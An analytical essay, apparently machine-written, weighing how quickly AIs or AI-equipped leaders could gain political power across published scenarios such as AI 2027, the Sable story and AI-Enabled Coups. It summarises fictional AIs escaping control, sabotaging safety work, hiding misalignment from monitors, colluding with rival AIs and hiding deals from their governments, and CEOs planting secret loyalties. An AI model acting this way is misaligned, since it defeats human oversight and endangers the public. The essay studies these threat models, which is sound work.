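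After about two years, the Omegas start using this trust. Their channels nudge viewers towards the political centre and soften old hostilities between countries. Their free online courses use videos that each shift students' views a little and make them want to watch the next. Support then grows for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these weaken the state, and under the last one, businesses that the Omegas secretly own take over the state's remaining work.

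Voters go along with this only partly because they are persuaded. The Omegas' companies also employ many laid-off people on community projects, pay for schools and clinics, and donate generously to local politicians. Tegmark notes that the poorest half of the world earned only about 4% of global income before Prometheus, so the companies could win these people's votes by sharing a modest part of their profits. Party machines do much the same without superintelligence when they hand out jobs before an election. This approach takes a great deal of money, so the rest of the tale depends heavily on what the Omegas earn in the first three months.

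The campaigns present the Omegas' candidates, picked by Prometheus, as moderates. Their opponents can't agree on what to fight for, and established industries compete for bailouts. The Humanitarian Alliance, which coordinates the community projects, ends up with a bigger budget than all governments combined, and many people feel more loyal to it than to their own country. The few dictators who refuse to be bought fall to coups or uprisings that the Omegas arrange.

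### The years that Tegmark leaves out

The Omegas control no government when the dated part of the tale ends, after about two years. Tegmark describes everything after that with phrases such as "before long" and "as time passed". Readers may still remember the tale as a very fast takeover, because it begins with an AI that becomes superhuman over a weekend.

Election calendars put a rough minimum on the missing years. If a country elects a parliament for five years just before the persuasion phase begins, its next election will be about seven years after launch, unless it holds one early. The Omegas might win sooner in countries with earlier elections, but a series of landslides around the world would take most of a decade if every country kept to its normal calendar. The new governments would then still have to pass their tax cuts and shrink their armies before the Alliance could replace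 them.

Tegmark's superintelligence takes far longer than Agent-5 to gain political power, even though it has more money and controls much of the world's media. It has to persuade hundreds of millions of voters, who can only act on election day, while Agent-5 needs to persuade only a few hundred officials, who can act on its advice the same day.

The tale also leaves out other delays. Competition authorities don't investigate a media company that grows from nothing to rival Disney in three months, and governments that normally object to foreign ownership of their main news channels never learn who the owners are. The Omegas' lawyers hide the ownership behind intermediaries, so for years no tax inspector, bank or disgruntled employee connects the companies. This secrecy shortens the political timeline more than any speech does. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*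 predicted that governments would permanently shut down the stock market if a single AI began winning most of the world's wealth on it. Governments could respond to the Omegas with similar force, but only if they knew that the companies had a single owner.

Tegmark's scenario still includes some delays. The Omegas' miracle drugs need clinical trials, and their scientists need time to understand Prometheus's discoveries. Robots replace most workers in farming, building and transport only "over the years to come". The Omegas also stay out of software and computer games, which could have earned them money sooner, because these might have given Prometheus a way to escape.

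The tale shows how people who control an AI might gain power, but it is less informative about an AI acting alone. Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark insists Prometheus would eventually escape human control. An AI that escaped after the elections would take over a world government without having won any votes for itself.

### Stories in which politics is a sideshow

In some later scenarios, the AI spends much less effort on voters and officials. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes one in which a fictional company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which escapes, expands and eventually causes a global pandemic. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to how a video version differs from the book,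 Sable's pivotal thinking takes sixteen hours on 200,000 chips.

An escaped AI like Sable only needs governments to fail to find it or fail to act together, at least until it can survive without people. It doesn't need anyone to pass a law or appoint it as an adviser, so it avoids most of the delays in AI 2027, including security clearances, procurement and the months that officials take to trust a new adviser. The remaining delays are mostly physical, because the AI still has to acquire computers, equipment and help.

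The book's pacing is poor evidence about how long this would take, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's speed partly to suit their readers. In an online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that real history often moves in sudden bursts but that a story that moved too quickly would have felt less plausible. They also tried to keep the story realistic.

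As an example of a burst, they mention the morning in August 1945 when people woke to the news of the atomic bomb. The news was sudden for newspaper readers, but the Manhattan Project had been running for about three years with a huge budget and the full backing of the US government, so it is a better example of secrecy than of speed.

In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's systems, sabotages the safety work and spreads to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases biological weapons. Finally, it expands from industrial bases it has prepared with human collaborators and outgrows what is left of human governments.

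U3 needs political influence mainly to get governments to fight each other. This is sensible for an AI with little time, since leaders who believe an attack is coming can order military action in hours, without a budget or a new law. But the plan still depends on institutions. Analysts would have to accept the false intelligence, their counterparts in other agencies and allied countries would have to miss the fraud, and leaders on both sides would have to keep fighting instead of talking to each other. If one government hesitated for six months, that would use up a quarter of Clymer's two-year timeline.

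In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that even AIs with roughly human abilities, well short of superintelligence, would be dangerous if enough of them worked together. They would need some property where nobody could shut them down. Human allies could own or rent it, so that it would officially be an ordinary human business and the authorities would find it hard to spot. From there the AIs could earn money, recruit more allies and develop military technology.

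Karnofsky's argument treats political leaders mainly as people the AIs might threaten into cooperating, along with the heads of companies. Their cooperation would protect the AIs and give them more options while they built up their strength. The AIs don't need to win public trust or formal authority, but they still need time to recruit people and make equipment, and they must conceal what they are doing throughout that time.

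Slow government hinders the AI in AI 2027 but helps the AIs in these three stories. Agent-5 wants a special economic zone, and a slow government is an obstacle to that, whereas Sable and U3 want to be left alone and benefit greatly from a government that needs a year to agree on what is happening. Evidence that governments are slow therefore counts against scenarios in which an AI works through them, but makes scenarios in which it bypasses them somewhat more plausible.

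People who expect humans to stay in control of AI also sometimes assume that it could bypass politics. Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leading state could use superintelligence to disarm its rivals quickly and with little loss to itself. Some of the doctrine's supporters would rather have democracies use their lead to press other countries to accept limits on the technology. That sounds much safer, but it would require treaty negotiations, which take time even between countries of very unequal strength.

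Reviewers disagree about how much detail the Sable story needs. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* for Astral Codex Ten, says the story comes with "appropriate caveats" that it is just an example. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book's overall argument urgent but "not well developed", and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. These gaps matter little if the story is only an illustration, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to fill them to defend a timetable.

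### Would a better planner find a faster route?

Their best answer is that nobody can list the routes in advance. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can be confident of losing to her. Similarly, we might have good reason to expect a superintelligence to get what it wants even if we don't know how. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence wouldn't adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans could foresee its failure. Finding a flaw in the Sable story would then prove very little, because a real Sable would have noticed the flaw too and done something else. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

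The grandmaster analogy is a strong argument against feeling safe because a particular story has a flaw, but it is a much weaker argument about speed. A beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win, but not that she will win in ten moves. The grandmaster also has to wait while her opponent thinks. If the fastest possible route to power includes a step that takes three years, even a better planner will need three years. Anyone who says there must be a quicker way around every such step is assuming the speed that the argument was supposed to explain.

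An AI has the social manipulation superpower only when it is better at manipulation than the rest of civilisation combined, so an AI with that superpower will of course get its way in politics. This definition makes it easy to overlook the uncertainty about whether greater intelligence would give an AI that power, and how soon. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* has a similar gap. It presents such takeovers as possible once AIs have certain dangerous capabilities, but does not estimate how long one would take.

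The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the one between a human and a mouse. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much bigger and more complex brains than mice but don't control the world.

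Other sceptics note that large projects take a long time even when clever, well-funded people want them finished. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. Scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, but there is no clear sign that science as a whole has sped up nearly as much. If experiments, materials and practical know-how limit progress, adding a great deal of intelligence might help less than one would expect.

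Their doubts about manipulation matter more for how quickly an AI could gain political influence. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence and a record of success, and it is unclear how an AI on a screen would inspire the same loyalty. It could hire a human to speak for it, but would then depend on that person. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its accounts, and if it somehow gained territory, they could impose sanctions or a blockade. Vladimir Putin has more power than an AI could easily acquire, and he has trouble getting his way with neighbouring countries.

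These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The F-35's development was slow partly because of how governments buy aircraft, and an AI that avoided that process might avoid some of the delay. Professional speedrunners finish video games far sooner than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do next. An AI that understood a technology well enough might likewise waste less time on failed experiments. In politics, plenty of people have held power without an army or public charisma because the ruler listened to them. Some sceptics also doubted that an AI would have any way to learn social skills, but that doubt is less plausible now that companies train chatbots partly on how people react to them.

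Even so, the replies show only that the delays could be shorter than they are for humans, not that they could shrink to weeks. A superintelligence that advises a ruler still depends on orders that take time to carry out. Planning skill can't shorten some political delays, such as the wait for a fixed election date, though a superintelligence may find a way to get what it wants without the election.

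Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that the comparison with a chess beginner has some truth but holds that people can still make useful estimates. It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. The same method would suit politics. One could choose a step such as a treaty or a new economic zone, assume that the AI gives perfect advice from the first day, and estimate how long the humans would still take. Scenario writers have seldom done this, and in the Omega tale only the political steps lack dates.

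A superintelligence might not want to move fast. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that doesn't age could be patient, and that restraint may be the more intelligent strategy. An AI that everybody already trusted could wait for officials to act at their own pace, but one that feared discovery, or expected a rival company to build a stronger AI next year, would have good reason to hurry and accept a worse plan.

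## People already in power who use AI to gain more

A president or the head of a large AI company already has the attention of officials, which an AI trying to influence a government usually has to gain first. A president can appoint agency heads and give orders that civil servants have a duty to carry out. A chief executive decides who may use the company's newest systems, can sign contracts and donate to campaigns, and can usually reach a minister by phone. An AI can't do any of this in its own name, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

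Of the five levels of influence, a head of government starts with formal authority. The head of an important AI company starts with access, and often with reliance when government offices already depend on the company's products. In AI 2027, Agent-5 needs about six months of direct contact with officials before they routinely accept its advice, whereas a new president's staff carry out lawful orders on the first day. Both kinds of leader still lack irreversible control, usually because too many other people would have to help them get it.

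### Doing without supporters

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or warn others about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI better than the top human experts could remove this obstacle. They describe three ways a leader could come to need fewer of these people.

A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. The leader would then not need to find supporters, test their loyalty and move them into the right jobs, which can take several years as officials retire and are replaced. Cheap AI labour would also let a government exercise legal powers it now lacks the staff to use, for instance by enforcing minor rules against its opponents.

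The report mentions the Saturday Night Massacre as a case of officials refusing an order. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that same evening. The refusals hardly delayed Nixon, but they showed the public that something was wrong, and the outcry helped end his presidency. With an obedient AI in place of these officials, Nixon would have saved only a few hours, but he would also have avoided the resignations.

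The leader still has to install the AI, and Davidson and colleagues don't expect full automation to happen overnight. In one illustration, a popular president puts loyal systems throughout the executive branch despite resignations and hostile press coverage, and the courts let him. The illustration includes no timeline. The process would surely involve budgets, contracts and lawsuits, though a president can begin by asking for software that improves public services, long before anyone suspects a power grab. A war or a pandemic could shorten the process, because officials check less carefully in an emergency.

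AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, who has no authority over ministries or the army and would ordinarily need years to fill them with allies. Secretly loyal systems avoid that delay because the government adopts them itself. But the executive has to wait for it to do so, and can't speed up adoption much without attracting attention. The report also says that with 2025 technology it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

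Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion and law. They would no longer have to wait for staff to do this work. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops could do a month's thinking in a day, and a company might run millions of copies. A president who wanted to weaken a watchdog could have AI analyse every legal route by the next morning, when the watchdog's lawyers would have barely started work.

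The size of this advantage depends on how far ahead the leading company is. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software progress alone would produce three years of improvement, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A rival four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. The advantage would be much smaller if competitors were only a few weeks behind, or if legislators and courts had the same systems as the president.

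The report leaves extremely powerful superpersuasion out of its main paths to a coup, so evidence that voters are hard to persuade would weaken its argument only somewhat. That evidence would make it less plausible that a head of state could win landslides through AI-designed campaigns and eventually dissolve the legislature, as in one of the report's illustrations. That leader also has to wait for elections. The same evidence would have little effect on the cases in which the leader relies on obedient staff.

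Slow institutions help people who already hold power more often than they hinder them. The report notes that complex antitrust cases often take many years, new laws can also take years, and blocking or delaying a political decision is usually easier than starting one. A company chief who already has the factories and the contracts only needs to keep the government from acting, and can employ an enormous number of AI lawyers to do it.

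### A chief executive's rise with Agent-5

Alex Kastner describes one such case in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. He borrows the dates and the fictional company, OpenBrain, from AI 2027 but makes different assumptions. In his scenario, developers can give their AIs the goals they want, but nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. OpenBrain is well ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive is power-hungry.

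| Date | His hold over the AI | His public position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | He has private use of a model that never refuses a request | Head of OpenBrain, afraid that the government will push him aside |
| August 2027 | He orders it to make OpenBrain's future models secretly loyal to him | He briefs officials every week |
| Rest of 2027 | Agent-4 serves him and passes its loyalty on to Agent-5 | The President sets up an Oversight Committee, where he has one vote and no special access |
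| Early 2028 | Agent-5 runs on all the country's AI data centres | The President merges rival projects into OpenBrain, and their leaders believe they share power |
| Late 2028 | Agent-5 writes his speeches and tilts social media in his favour | A political ally wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser |
| No date | Agent-5 remains loyal | He fills the President's staff with his own people and makes the real decisions |

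The President uses the Defense Production Act, the US law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to carry out the merger. The chief executive ends up like a Japanese shogun, with the President as a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats negotiate with the chief executive before the two presidents shake hands. The public learns of his dominance so gradually that people joke about it before they accept it as fact.

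His position saves him the most time at the beginning. He goes from a vague idea to a secretly loyal AI in about a month, because he already has many of the permissions he needs and his employees grant him the rest when he asks, without the explanation they would require from a junior engineer.

After that the chief executive is no faster than Agent-5 in AI 2027, to which officials routinely defer by mid-2028. Because he wants a visible role, he has to wait until his ally wins the election in November 2028, and presumably until the new president takes office in January, about seventeen months after he gave his order. Kastner suggests a quicker route, modelled on Gerald Ford's, in which the vice president resigns over a scandal, the chief executive replaces him, and then the president leaves office too. Ford's rise took ten months, and both houses of Congress had to confirm him as vice president.

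According to the story, he is already in "an essentially winning position" in August 2027. This seems too early, for much the same reason that AI 2027 seems to date the loss of control too early. In early 2028, rival company leaders suspect him and get permission to have their own AIs examine Agent-5. The AIs find nothing because Agent-5 is too advanced for them, but he is still at risk at that point, since he would probably go to prison if they found something.

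The chief executive also trusts his AI remarkably quickly. AI Futures Project acknowledges that an AI loyal to him would look the same from the outside as one that was using him and planned to discard him later. A more cautious man would want a long track record before risking his freedom on the AI's loyalty.

Assuming AIs themselves don't take over, the AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%. The guesses don't cover how long this would take.

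### Why he doesn't use the army

In an earlier version, the chief executive took power in a military coup. Kastner dropped the coup because he thought a superintelligence able to defeat the human military with robots could probably also take power in a less heavy-handed way. He also thought a coup might cause a lot of needless turmoil and resistance, even with a superintelligence behind it. He chose the political route because it is quieter, and he never claims that it is the fastest.

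The change makes the story depend on how much quiet manipulation can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed that slightly biased media and a little sabotage of opponents could multiply the chief executive's odds of success by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter doubted that TikTok could have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, even one who started from as strong a position as the chief executive's. A large shift in power would be hard to hide from the people losing it. But the commenter thought the plan would be more likely than not to work if the AI had wildly superhuman political skill.

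In reply, Kastner tentatively suggested that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough. The AI would also need detailed knowledge of everyone involved and the ability to influence all of them in a coordinated way. He added that the chief executive starts with power and prestige, and is the kind of person who might have risen some of the way through luck and political talent alone.

Coordination is the most interesting item on Kastner's list because no human politician has it. A party leader can brief her own side but doesn't also advise her opponents. Agent-5 advises nearly everyone ambitious, so it can give the chief executive's rivals slightly worse advice at key moments. This works only if the rivals all use Agent-5 too and follow its advice on important decisions. If a rival kept a human strategist or subscribed to a competitor's model, Agent-5 would lose most of this advantage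 over him.

The head start also weakens the case that the AI is decisive. As the commenter pointed out, if the chief executive would have a 10% chance of taking over without any secret loyalty, that is already alarming and the secret loyalty is a distraction.

### Checks that work at human speed

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has also argued that existing safeguards may fail even if nobody stages a coup. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi this in an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Laws, elections, the press and social norms all limit how much power one group can gather, but they developed over centuries when everyone worked at human speed and had roughly human abilities. Someone with a vast AI workforce might be able to get around them before anyone could respond.

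This is convincing for checks that have to act in order to stop something, such as a newspaper that has to find the story or a prosecutor who has to build a case. A veto is different because the leader can't proceed without approval. If a leader needs a two-thirds vote to change the constitution, slow legislators delay the leader, and thinking a thousand times faster doesn't produce the votes. The leaders best placed to benefit from fast AI are therefore those whose office already gives them enough authority to proceed without asking.

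Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, including most of the elite. Billionaires, rival AI companies and party donors would all lose influence if a handful of people took control. They are powerful now and would stay powerful for some time while AI replaced other people's jobs, so they would probably see the danger and resist early.

Hadshar gave several reasons why they might not. If AI improves very suddenly, institutions may have no time to respond. If it improves more slowly, people may not notice what is happening, because companies keep their best models and their deals with governments secret, and ordinary lobbying looks much like the start of a permanent gain in power. Elites will also have other worries, such as war or unemployment. Some may be bought off, since anyone who owned capital could become enormously rich. She thinks elites already neglect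 their own interests in other areas, including the risk that AI kills everyone, which they disagree about and often pay little attention to.

But she conceded that if the danger were easy to see and nothing else seemed more pressing, people would fight it "tooth and nail". So the disagreement is mostly about how visible the danger would be. Her comparison with extinction risk is also weaker than it seems, because extinction threatens no one in particular, while a rival chief executive who is about to lose his company knows who is responsible and already has lawyers. In Kastner's story, the rivals object within months but fail because their AIs can't expose Agent-5, which is due more to OpenBrain's technical lead than to inattention among the elite.

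Democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their own power, supports Hadshar's view more. The coup report mentions Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, where leaders made progress toward this even though many powerful people stood to lose and the press covered it openly. But these cases took years, and Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, after eight years. Opponents who miss the early signs may still get another chance if elections can still remove a government.

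### How long it would take

*AI-Enabled Coups* says very little about timing. It reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and one of its example scenarios begins in 2030. It doesn't say how many months or years would pass between a leader getting such an AI and gaining irreversible control.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, gives the longest dated account, in a deliberately simplified story. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government puts all American AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The President tries to block an Apex merger but gives up when the council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict disaster. By 2035, executives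 of the merging companies could seize the council outright but have no need to. This takes them six years, even though they start with seats on the council, while Kastner's chief executive has an ally in the White House in under two. Neither story is a forecast, so the difference mostly shows how freely writers can choose the timing.

Part of the difference comes from which stages of a power grab each author counts. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the article, Hadshar wrote that she thinks it would be difficult for one person to end up in charge without a power grab. She was unsure whether to try to prevent one at the last stage or earlier, when it would look like a gradual erosion of checks and balances. A seizure that takes days might follow a decade of erosion. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but that doesn't show that a stable democracy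 could become vulnerable to such a small force within days.

Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that only some routes to power depend on fast AI progress. A company would need a very large and sudden lead to build a robot army in secret, but a head of state could fill the government and the military with personally loyal AI systems bought from several evenly matched companies over many years. When Qureshi suggested that armed forces adopt technology slowly, Hadshar said she found this more worrying than reassuring, because an army that had bought little AI would have little practice in vetting it and might then rush to adopt it when frightened by a rival power.

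An AI that faces no threat can take the slow route, but a US president has limited time. Voters can elect the same president only twice, which normally means eight years in office. A president who needed twelve years to automate the government with loyal AI systems would have to get around that rule before the systems were ready to help, or leave them to a successor who could retrain them.

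## Scenarios in which governments set the pace

Fixed terms and election dates also bind officials who want to keep AI under control. A few scenarios are about such officials and have to specify how long each political step takes. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is the most detailed. It begins in October 2027, when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which some of OpenBrain's researchers suspect is misaligned. In this ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

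### Merging an industry in a month

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, and weaker models read the messages. Several dozen outside researchers join the company and put the same questions to isolated copies, which contradict each other. These contradictions are enough to get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, also reasons in English, so people can follow its thinking, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

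OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. In November 2027, the President tries to regain it by using the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the most advanced AI projects of five other American companies. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%.

The AI Futures Project team make a month seem possible by having the other companies' leaders accept a soft form of nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. A chief executive who refused could go to court, and lawyers would surely argue about whether the Act lets a President make one company sell its computers to another. Congress has almost no part in this, mainly providing a few payments to people who have lost their jobs, similar to those it made during the Covid pandemic.

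The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules the AIs should follow. Every member can also read the logs of all conversations with the models, which makes it hard for any one member to get a superintelligence's help in plotting against the others.

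### Who commands the AIs

Some members of this committee fantasise about taking over the world, and a box in the scenario explains how they might do it. Much of the box covers robot armies and secret loyalties, as the coup report by Davidson and colleagues does, but it also describes routes that need less preparation. The President could argue that as commander-in-chief he should have direct command of military AIs. A chief executive could give the same order as in Kastner's story, which the AI Futures Project team think would probably not even be illegal. In a footnote, the team imagine each man telling himself that he has to act before the other does.

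Nobody attempts a power grab in November. Some of the people who could attempt one have scruples, and others fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. To prevent power grabs, the team suggests giving powerful abilities to many people at once and having many people monitor the most dangerous uses.

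The committee still has a great deal of unelected power. The team think it would eventually have to either hand this power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, and they find both outcomes plausible. They also expect that the members would have mostly settled this struggle among themselves in 2028, even if outsiders still couldn't tell the result in 2030. A small group could therefore complete a takeover before the country holds an apparently normal election.

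### Failed talks, then a treaty

In one scenario, American and Chinese diplomats in December 2027 consider doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI, merging their research or creating an international regulator. Engineers in both countries think they could check whether the other side was complying with an agreement. Their governments aren't convinced, and neither wants to look weak, so they do nothing, except that the US tightens its export controls.

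By February 2028 a newer model, Safer-3, is advising the President on foreign policy. It describes three strategies: hold back, race or make a deal. The President decides to race, and both countries announce special economic zones. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories and converting them to make robots. The zones are operating by May.

That is even quicker than in the race ending. The team admit that no country has converted assembly lines this fast, but reply that superintelligences could guide each worker through a phone camera while tracking every supplier. They also cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take this with "a massive grain of salt". Their reply covers only construction, so it leaves the same legal gap around the zones as in the race ending.

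Safer-4, a superintelligent AI, arrives in April. At a summit in June, the AIs effectively steer the talks. Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their own model, DeepCent-2. In July, DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to divide the resources of outer space between them. The two AIs also draft a peace treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments accept the treaty and begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, a process that takes several more months.

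The two governments go from failure to agreement in seven months. In December they already had the technical means to check a deal, at least in theory. By July, each has a trusted AI adviser telling it the checks will work, and public opinion favours a deal. If leaders took two years to trust an AI's advice on national survival, the treaty would have to wait until then, unless something else gave them reason to believe the engineers.

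An AI gains influence over foreign policy about as fast in the slowdown ending as in the race ending. In February the President asks Safer-3 a question and makes up his own mind. Five months later he accepts a treaty that its successor, Safer-4, has negotiated. The better outcome depends on Safer-4 being aligned, and the team say they made optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could achieve this.

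### An election with AI on both sides

By the Super Tuesday primaries of March 2028, AI is voters' top concern, and they mostly want it to stop. The Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence and avoids boasting about American progress in AI.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the Oversight Committee has to decide who may use it. Since all members can read the logs, nobody can get its advice in secret. Some argue that a sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, because the public would benefit too. Others reply that the public would benefit just as much if the other candidates could ask. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member who lost the argument might go to the press.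 The committee also expects Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if it chose the next President.

Under this rule, if one candidate can have the AI write speeches, so can the other. When the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposing party can get it too, and can try to stop him from taking all the credit.

In AI 2027, the Vice President is trailing badly in March but leads by five points in September. The scenario attributes this to the administration releasing more information, the arms build-up slowing and the peace deal with China. The recovery is easier to believe because the scenario doesn't attribute it to brilliant speeches or superhuman persuasion. But only a government can release its own information, slow its arms build-up or sign a treaty, so the governing party has a large advantage even though both candidates can ask the AI Safer-4 for advice.

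The administration gets further help in May, when a smaller version of Safer-4 is released to the public with instructions to "improve public sentiment around AI". In an election about AI, this would probably help the Vice President even if the model never mentioned him. The equal-access rule, as described, doesn't address this.

In the scenario, the election takes place in November as usual, and the Vice President wins easily. His opponent had wanted Congress to control the AIs, but the Vice President had replied that Congress would be much too slow. The scenario has him accept his party's nomination at a convention in May, although the two main parties have held their conventions in July or later for decades.

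### A government project by 2027 or 2028

A year before AI 2027, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a larger role for the state in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected the US government to have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, because he didn't believe a startup could handle superintelligence. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for far more chips and electricity. AI companies might keep their names and work with the government roughly as defence contractors do.

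Aschenbrenner's main precedent for this speed was Covid. The US government paid it little attention for weeks in early 2020 and then spent trillions of dollars almost at once. This is good evidence that a frightened legislature can pay people quickly, but the government already had agencies to send out the cheques. A secret research project would need buildings, staff with security clearances and somebody with the authority to run it. Aschenbrenner's dates are easier to believe if "some form of" project can mean a contract and a few officials on site rather than a second Manhattan Project.

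In AI 2027, the American AI projects merge in November 2027, which fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast well. This is only weak confirmation, because Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, also came from OpenAI and shares many of Aschenbrenner's assumptions about how fast AI would improve.

They differ more over China. Aschenbrenner wanted the US to build a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. He gave no date for such an agreement. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* similarly recommends tight controls on chip exports to keep America ahead, and describes what 2028 might look like with and without that lead.

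### Rival AIs and a treaty in under four weeks

Governments act fastest in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario in which OpenBrain has two close American competitors. The AI Futures Project assumes that the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*, and gives AI persuasion a bigger role.

In one scenario, an AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software in the late spring of 2027, and four patients die. Congress then passes a law that requires AI companies to give their best models to the Department of Energy for testing and includes $1.5 billion for safety research. This is quick but not absurd, since Congress had been debating the bill for a long time.

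The memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model made by the competitor Elaris Labs, to test each other. The tests take about a week and the results are ambiguous, but he has Agent-4 shut down before the end of the month. In early November he uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs.

Competition makes these decisions easier. In AI 2027, shutting down Agent-4 means giving up the country's best AI, whereas in this scenario officials can replace a model they shut down with one of similar ability. This could plausibly let them act faster, even if their procedures stayed the same.

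They are still too slow to contain Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and also escapes onto computers around the world. On 5 November it publishes itself online and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them resist American domination. More than a dozen governments refuse American inspections and cautiously start using it for minor tasks. By the end of November, many countries have put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles.

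On the five-level scale of influence, Agent-4 rises from having access to having limited formal authority in under four weeks, far faster than Agent-5. In the scenario, this happens because these governments fear the US more than they fear Agent-4. That fear might well lead them to listen to Agent-4. It is much harder to believe that generals would connect it to their missiles within a month of Washington declaring it probably misaligned, however persuasive it was. They would have to test it with their own equipment, and some would suspect an American trick.

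On 4 December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if the US doesn't stop developing AI. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal instead. By the end of the month, the US, China and several other countries have signed a treaty. Permanent verification won't be ready for months, so in January 2028 the signatories switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which inspectors can check by looking.

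### Plan A and its patient schedule

*AI 2040: Plan A* has the slowest politics of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, and its dates are recommendations. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains on Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while China and everyone else have to behave believably.

In one scenario, people keep asking both presidential candidates during the US election campaign what they will do about AI, and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. In the late 2020s, after several frightening advances, the US government concludes that it can't control the situation while racing China. The President proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it shares many of the US government's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

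The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The team think the governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips. They would then move the chips to data centres that each side could inspect. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

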